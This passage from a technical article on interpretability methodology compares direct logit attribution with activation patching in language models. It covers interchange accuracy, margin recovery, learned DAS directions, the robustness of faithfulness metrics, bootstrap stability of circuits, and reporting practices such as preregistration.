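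Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output at the final token with its output on the same question without the cue, and ranked heads by how many answers each restored. They then patched the eight highest-ranked heads together, mostly on flips not used in the ranking. This restored 69–92% of the right answers in three models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), pooled over four types of cue. Random sets of eight restored at most 8%. This comparison matters because a patch might change an answer just by disrupting the model.

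Gupta and colleagues' ranking could still miss a head that weakens the cue's influence but doesn't restore any answer on its own. The effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, so a ranking by single-head flips would be least reliable there. They also measured how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option, a continuous score that can detect shifts too small to change an answer. They used this score to compare stages of training, but ranked the heads for the eight-head test by flips alone.

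Heimersheim and Nanda accept accuracy for this sort of confirmation, where researchers test whether a complete proposed circuit produces the right answer and all reasonable metrics should agree. Partial effects matter when researchers explore a model one component at a time, and accuracy can hide them because it has a threshold. The eight-head test is close to confirmation, but the ranking that selected the heads was exploratory.

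### Testing whether a component carries a variable

Interchange accuracy also has a theoretical basis in Geiger and colleagues' work on causal models. A researcher proposes a simple model of the computation, such as "check whether the number is above 5, then choose the answer". If a component carries the result of that check, swapping its activation should produce the same answer as swapping the result in the simple model. The natural score is therefore how often the patched network gives that answer. A component that moves the margin only halfway toward that answer may contribute to the result of the check, but it doesn't pass the test.

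Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, use flips in this way. Their prompts give a rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. The receiver's number is above 5, so its answer is "dog". They patched the residual stream at the final token, one layer at a time, from donors whose rule exchanged the two answers:

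| Donor's number | Donor's answer | Expected result if the layer carries the truth of the condition | Expected result if the layer carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| 5 or below | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, patches at layers 20 to 22 followed the truth of the condition. The first donor never changed the answer, and the second changed it 97–100% of the time. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the first donor changed the answer 99% of the time while the second never did. Recovery can't measure the second donor's effect, because that donor and the receiver have the same answer and so almost the same margin. The raw margin change could measure it, but the hypothesis is about which answer appears.

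Thavarasa and Sukumar count a flip only if the two answers together hold at least 0.30 of the probability. This excludes patches that disrupt the output so badly that both answers become very unlikely, with one slightly ahead of the other. Under this rule, replacing the activation with a random vector of the same length produced flips only about 2% of the time. The rule is still looser than greedy decoding. If "cat" has a probability of 0.20, "dog" has 0.15 and some other word has 0.40, the patch can count as a flip to "cat" even though the model would output neither animal.

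They also report recovery, but their layer-by-layer results use flips, so they don't show whether recovery would rank the layers differently. They give both scores for one group of ten heads in Gemma-3-12B, where patching recovered 58% of the margin and flipped 91% of answers. These figures are compatible because, if the donor and receiver margins are equal and opposite, any patch that recovers more than half the gap between them changes the answer. Recovering slightly more than half on most prompts is then enough for a high flip rate.

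Flip rates can also reach their ceiling and stop distinguishing between components. In Qwen3-8B, a donor that changed both the truth of the condition and the answer flipped at least 95% of answers across a range of layers starting at 23. Thavarasa and Sukumar had decided in advance to select the layer with the most flips, so a few prompts determined the choice. For the Tamil prompts, the rule selected layer 25, which fell just short of the cutoff on a second test that layer 23 passed. A continuous readout might have separated these layers, unless recovery had also levelled off.

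Perfect interchange accuracy doesn't prove that a network has a reusable variable. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a small set of directions to exchange "dog" and "cat", and the exchange worked on every test prompt in all three models. The same directions exchanged "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. They had found a way to switch between two particular words, but no evidence of a general step that assigns answers to conditions.

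### Which wrong answers the score includes

With more than two options, a continuous readout has to combine the wrong answers somehow. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, asked small models multiple-choice questions after telling them to act as, say, "a good student" or "a bad student". They selected questions that a model answered correctly with one persona and wrongly with the other, then patched from the correct run into the wrong one. They checked whether the right option became the highest of the four, and also measured

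$$\Delta_r = \Delta l_{\text{correct}} - \Delta \bar{l},$$

where $\Delta l_{\text{correct}}$ is the change in the right option's logit and $\Delta \bar{l}$ is the change in the average logit of all four options. Since that average includes the right option, $\Delta_r$ equals three-quarters of the change in its lead over the average wrong option.

This score can rise while the model moves further from the right answer. Suppose a patch adds 1 to the right option and 2 to the strongest wrong one, and lowers the other two by 2 each. The average over the four options falls by 0.25, so $\Delta_r$ is +1.25, but the right option falls by 1 relative to the strongest wrong one. The two readouts can disagree about direction as well as size, even on a single question.

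The largest values of $\Delta_r$ in Llama 3.2 1B came from patching early MLP layers (1 to 3) and middle attention layers (9 to 11). When Poonia and Jain patched only the direct contribution of each MLP layer, just the last few layers had any effect, so the early layers act through later components. They plot both readouts for each layer but don't say whether the ranking changes.

The choice of questions probably makes flips easy to obtain. For Llama 3.2 1B, only 71 to 300 of about 14,000 questions were suitable for each pair of personas. Changing one or two words reversed the answers to these questions, so many of the margins were probably close to zero, where even a small patch can change the top option. The flip rates would probably be lower on a typical sample of questions.

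### When training chooses what to patch

A larger score is harder to interpret when a researcher has trained the intervention to produce it. *Whose Effect Is It?* examines learned directions that change a model's output more than replacing the whole activation does. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges whether a film review is positive or negative. Replacing the whole final state at the last token moves the margin by exactly as much as replacing the entire input, but a single direction trained with DAS moves it three times as much.

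Patching one direction of an activation can move the logit difference more than patching the whole activation, because the remaining directions can move it the opposite way. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole patch moves the logit difference by 6 and one direction moves it by 18, the remaining directions move it by about −12. A large score for one direction therefore doesn't show that it carries the concept more cleanly than the whole activation does.

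Most of the excess comes from the training objective. The usual objective for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect, so DAS selects directions that leave out the opposing part. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead lowered its effect at the final state to near that value across fourteen models.

Interchange accuracy can hide this excess. Suppose the margin starts at −3. A whole-state patch that takes it to +3 and a learned direction that takes it to +15 each count as one flip. But a learned direction might also change the answer on pairs where the whole-state patch doesn't, and then interchange accuracy exaggerates the effect too. This happens in Makelov and colleagues' results, where the learned residual direction beats the full residual stream on both readouts, with a decrease of 140.7% against 123.6% and an interchange accuracy of 74.8% against 54.8%.

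*Whose Effect Is It?* notes that other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' explanation of the MLP direction as a normally unused pathway. Its own comparison doesn't depend on that explanation, since the learned MLP direction has a larger effect (46.7%) than the full activation (−8%) whatever the mechanism. Ordinary activation patching of a whole head or layer doesn't have this problem, because it copies the donor's activation without training anything.

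## How to report the two results together

Putting a DLA ranking next to a patching ranking shows that the two differ, but not why. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli call their two results "complementary rather than convergent", but that description doesn't explain which difference between the methods reversed the order. A researcher can find out by starting with one method and changing one choice at a time until it becomes the other, measuring again after each change. The sequence below follows from the formulas for the two methods and isn't an established protocol.

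### Changing one choice at a time

All six measurements use the same pairs of inputs, the same components and the same token position.

1. **DLA on the correct logit.** This is what the component adds to the receiver's answer.
2. **DLA on the margin.** Subtract what the component adds to the donor's answer. If the ranking changes here, some component raises both answers.
3. **Contrast.** Subtract the component's margin DLA on the receiver from its margin DLA on the donor. A change here means that some component contributes much the same on both inputs.
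4. **Direct patch.** In the receiver's final stream, replace only this component's term with the donor's, then normalise again. A change here comes from the final normalisation.
5. **Full patch, scored by margin.** Insert the donor's output during the receiver's run and let everything later recompute. A change here comes from later components, which may pass on, amplify or cancel the effect.
6. **Full patch, scored by flips.** Use the same patched runs. A change here comes from the threshold, for instance because the effect is uneven across pairs or a third token ranks first.

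The contrast should use the receiver's normalisation scale for both inputs. With $r$ for the receiver's final stream and $u_m$ for the margin's readout vector, the contrast and the direct patch are then

$$\frac{u_m \cdot (c_D - c_R)}{\sigma(r)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{u_m \cdot r'}{\sigma(r')} - \frac{u_m \cdot r}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad r' = r - c_R + c_D.$$

They differ only in whether the scale changes. If the researcher divides the donor's term by the donor's own scale instead, the contrast already includes part of the normalisation's effect.

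Comparing the direct patch with the full patch also distinguishes two cases that Heimersheim and Nanda warn look identical under ordinary patching. A component may affect the output only through a later component, in which case the direct patch has no effect, or it may affect the output directly while a later component boosts or cancels its signal.

### The first worked example

In the earlier example with one MLP and one attention layer, A is the receiver's answer and B is the donor's. The model is additive and its normalisation is fixed, so the contrast, the direct patch and the full patch give the same numbers.

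| Measurement | MLP | Attention | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA on A's logit | 6 | 4 | MLP |
| DLA on the margin of A over B | 0.5 | 3 | Attention |
| Contrast, donor minus receiver | −1 | −6 | Attention |
| Direct patch, margin change | −1 | −6 | Attention |
| Full patch, margin change | −1 | −6 | Attention |
| Full patch, answer changes to B | No | Yes | Attention |

The order changes as soon as B's logit enters the score. A paper could print this:

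> On the input with answer A, the MLP adds 6 to A's logit and attention adds 4, but the MLP adds almost as much to B's logit as to A's. A leads B by 3.5 logits, and attention supplies 3 of them. Replacing attention's output with its output from the input with answer B puts B ahead by 2.5 and changes the answer to B. The same replacement for the MLP leaves A ahead by 2.5.

The diagnosis can depend on the order of the steps. On A's logit alone, the MLP's contribution falls from 6 on the receiver to 5.5 on the donor, and attention's falls from 4 to 1. A researcher who compared the two inputs before adding the rival answer would therefore see attention move into first place, and would attribute the disagreement to the difference between level and contrast. But adding the rival answer alone would also reverse the ranking in this example. To check for this, the researcher can test each change separately,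 starting from DLA on the correct logit each time.

### Scores that depend on the procedure

In circuit research, scores can change substantially when researchers vary details that seem minor. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied faithfulness, the share of a model's behaviour that remains after ablating everything outside a proposed circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in which parts they ablated, what values they substituted and at which token positions, among other choices.

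Miller and colleagues then retested the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has a published score of 87%. Scores were much higher when they ablated individual connections between components instead of whole components. The median was well over 100% in the version that best matches the published circuit. Scores were lower when they substituted activations from other prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position.

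Averaging the margins before dividing gave lower scores than computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. Recovery can also depend on this order. Suppose the donor's and receiver's margins are 10 apart in one pair and 0.1 apart in another, and a patch moves the receiver's margin by 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The recoveries are 50% and 500%, which average 275%, but dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 54%.

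*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces extreme scores to this division. When a circuit's faithfulness was measured on single prompts, the scores furthest from perfect came mostly from prompts where the full model barely distinguished the two inputs. In absolute terms, the circuit tended to be closer to the model on those prompts. A paper that reports recovery should therefore also give the margin change in logits and say whether it averaged before dividing or divided first.

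### How stable a ranking is

A component's patching effect also varies from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 Small, and their standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With that much variation, 100 independent prompt pairs give a mean effect with a standard error of about 5% of the mean, which is enough to separate components whose effects are far apart. Separating a mean effect of 1.0 from one of 0.9 by two standard errors would take about 180 pairs, if the two effects vary independently.

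Fast gradient-based estimates were noisier, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They would need at least four times as many pairs to reach the same relative precision, and adding pairs wouldn't correct any systematic error in the approximation.

Small fluctuations matter more once a researcher applies a cutoff. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.561 across models and tasks, about what two top-ten lists have if they share seven entries. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or roughly nine shared entries, for calling a circuit stable.

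These figures come from circuits built with gradient estimates, so they don't measure how stable a ranking by exact patching would be. But a researcher can check a disagreement between DLA and patching the same way, by resampling the pairs, recomputing both rankings each time, and reporting how often the reversal appears. If the two methods' top-ten lists share seven components, and each method's own lists also share only seven across resamples, the difference between the methods may be noise.

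The resampled units have to be the ones that are independent in the data. In the add-7 experiment, only seven numbers carry into the overflow digit, so resampling a few hundred pairs built from them would give intervals that are too narrow. Resampling the numbers themselves avoids this. Networks trained from different seeds can also distribute the computation differently across components, so a claim about an architecture needs an interval across seeds. Results from a single pretrained model support claims about that model only.

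The evidence on rewording is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were fairly stable under paraphrasing, with an average overlap of 0.799. But Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement sentences, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. A circuit averaged over several templates can be stable even if it doesn't match the circuit for any one template. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends breaking results down in general because averages can hide important effects, and breaking them down by template makes sense here.

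### What to state

Miller and colleagues recommend describing the procedure precisely, and Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting stability and justifying the settings. The table applies their advice to a comparison of DLA with patching. Items marked "inferred" in the last column follow from the causes of disagreement rather than from a published recommendation.

| State | Why it matters | Basis |
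|---|---|---|
| Target token and rival | Another rival can reverse the ranking | Inferred |
| Token positions | DLA and a patch may cover different positions | Miller and colleagues |
| Choice of donor and direction of the patch | Both determine which components can have an effect | Heimersheim and Nanda; Miller and colleagues |
| Which later components recompute | This separates direct from total effects | Miller and colleagues |
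| Final normalisation, frozen or recomputed | Freezing it can misstate direct effects | Inferred |
| Distribution of the receivers' margins | It sets how large an effect must be to cause a flip | Inferred |
| Whether a flip means any change or a change to the donor's answer | Disruption can cause the first without the second | Inferred |
| Number of pairs and of distinct inputs, with intervals across examples | Effects vary between inputs | Méloux and colleagues, for intervals |
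| Intervals across training seeds | Retrained networks may differ | Inferred |
| The same scores for random components | Some patches change answers by disrupting the model | Inferred |

The random components should be the same kind as the ones under study and come from similar layers, because patching an early MLP can disrupt far more than patching a late head. Gupta and colleagues' random sets of eight heads are a good example of such a baseline.

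A label such as "corrupted" isn't enough to describe the donor prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes to the prompt, such as swapping the order of two names, for exploring what one component does, and wide changes for confirming a whole circuit.

### Which claim each result supports

The wording of a claim should match the measurement behind it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
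|---|---|---|
| "Adds most to the logit" | DLA on the correct logit | Whether the component favours this answer over its rival |
| "Carries the difference between these inputs" | A large margin change from a donor patch | Whether the component computes the difference or passes it on |
| "Is enough to change the answer" | A donor patch that produces the donor's answer | Which earlier components the effect relies on |
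| "Is needed for the answer" | A patch or ablation that removes the answer | Whether the answer would survive a different replacement value |

Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how much the last two claims can differ. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the receiver is a pair of random words, inserting the neuron's activation from "Nobel Peace" is enough to restore the answer, because that activation already includes the effect of the head's output. Inserting only the head's output isn't enough. But if the receiver is "Nobel Peace", replacing either the head's output or the neuron's activation with its value from random words breaks the answer, so the model needs both.

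Whether a component is needed also depends on what replaces it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input, so replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. Setting it to zero, however, breaks the computation. An earlier evaluation counted this connection as part of the true circuit, even though the search methods it tested replace activations with values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the true circuit and to run the search methods, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

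For the name task, they advise zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what selects between names. The claim should therefore specify what replaced the component's output, as in "the model depends on this head's output differing from its average".

If ablating a component has little effect, that doesn't show the component is unnecessary, because backup heads may have replaced its contribution. DLA also doesn't show what would happen under an intervention. For this reason, Nadaf's library returns attribution and patching results as separate types of object.

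### Choosing the main measure in advance

Reporting six measurements gives a researcher six chances to find a favourable one. If two components were equally important and the measurements were independent, there would be a 98% chance that at least one measurement ranked the researcher's preferred component first. The real measurements overlap heavily, so the chance would be lower, but the risk remains. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns of the same risk in another kind of AI experiment, where researchers can switch outcomes or report them selectively.

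The remedy is to choose the main measure before looking at the results and to report the others whatever they show. The choice depends on the question. Margin DLA is suited to finding which components write the preference into the output. A full patch scored by margin is suited to finding which components make the model treat two inputs differently, and flips to the donor's answer are suited to finding which components can change what a user sees. These pairings are inferred, but they fit Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to tabulate several metrics and trust the margin most when exploring.

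*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models keep through pretraining, shows that this is practical. The researchers committed every confirmatory metric, threshold and predicted direction to version control before the relevant data existed or anyone had read them. They listed the predictions that failed along with those that passed, and separately marked any they couldn't score because a validity check had failed.

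*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, but that researchers who have tried it recommend it overall. It also notes that AI venues don't require preregistration. Preregistering doesn't stop anyone from committing to a poor measure. For exploratory work, an easier option is to choose the measure and the components using half of the prompts and report results from the other half.

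### Keeping the cost down

In the full sequence, only the full patch needs a separate run for each component. DLA, the contrast and the direct patch all use stored outputs from one ordinary run on each input, so they need no extra runs however many components the model has.

That run is still an obstacle on large models. At Nadaf's rate of 30 minutes to patch all 64 components on one pair, 200 pairs would take about 100 hours, or 25 hours if only 16 components were patched. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, then moving to smaller components and then to single paths. They also suggest using gradient-based estimates to speed up the search.

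A shortlist based on DLA alone would leave out components that act through later layers, such as the S-inhibition heads, while gradient estimates can miss components whose direct and indirect effects cancel. Combining the top components from DLA and gradient estimates, then patching them exactly, is safer. The shortlist should also come from different prompts than the final scores. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls for methods that handle many simultaneous tests when researchers screen thousands of neurons, and the same concern applies to heads. If none of 1,024 heads had any effect, about 51 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

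Patching a random sample of the components left off the shortlist shows how much the screen may have missed. If none of 30 sampled components has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the components off the shortlist do. In a model with 1,024 heads, that could still be around 100 heads, so the researcher can compare the patched components but can't claim to have ranked the whole model.
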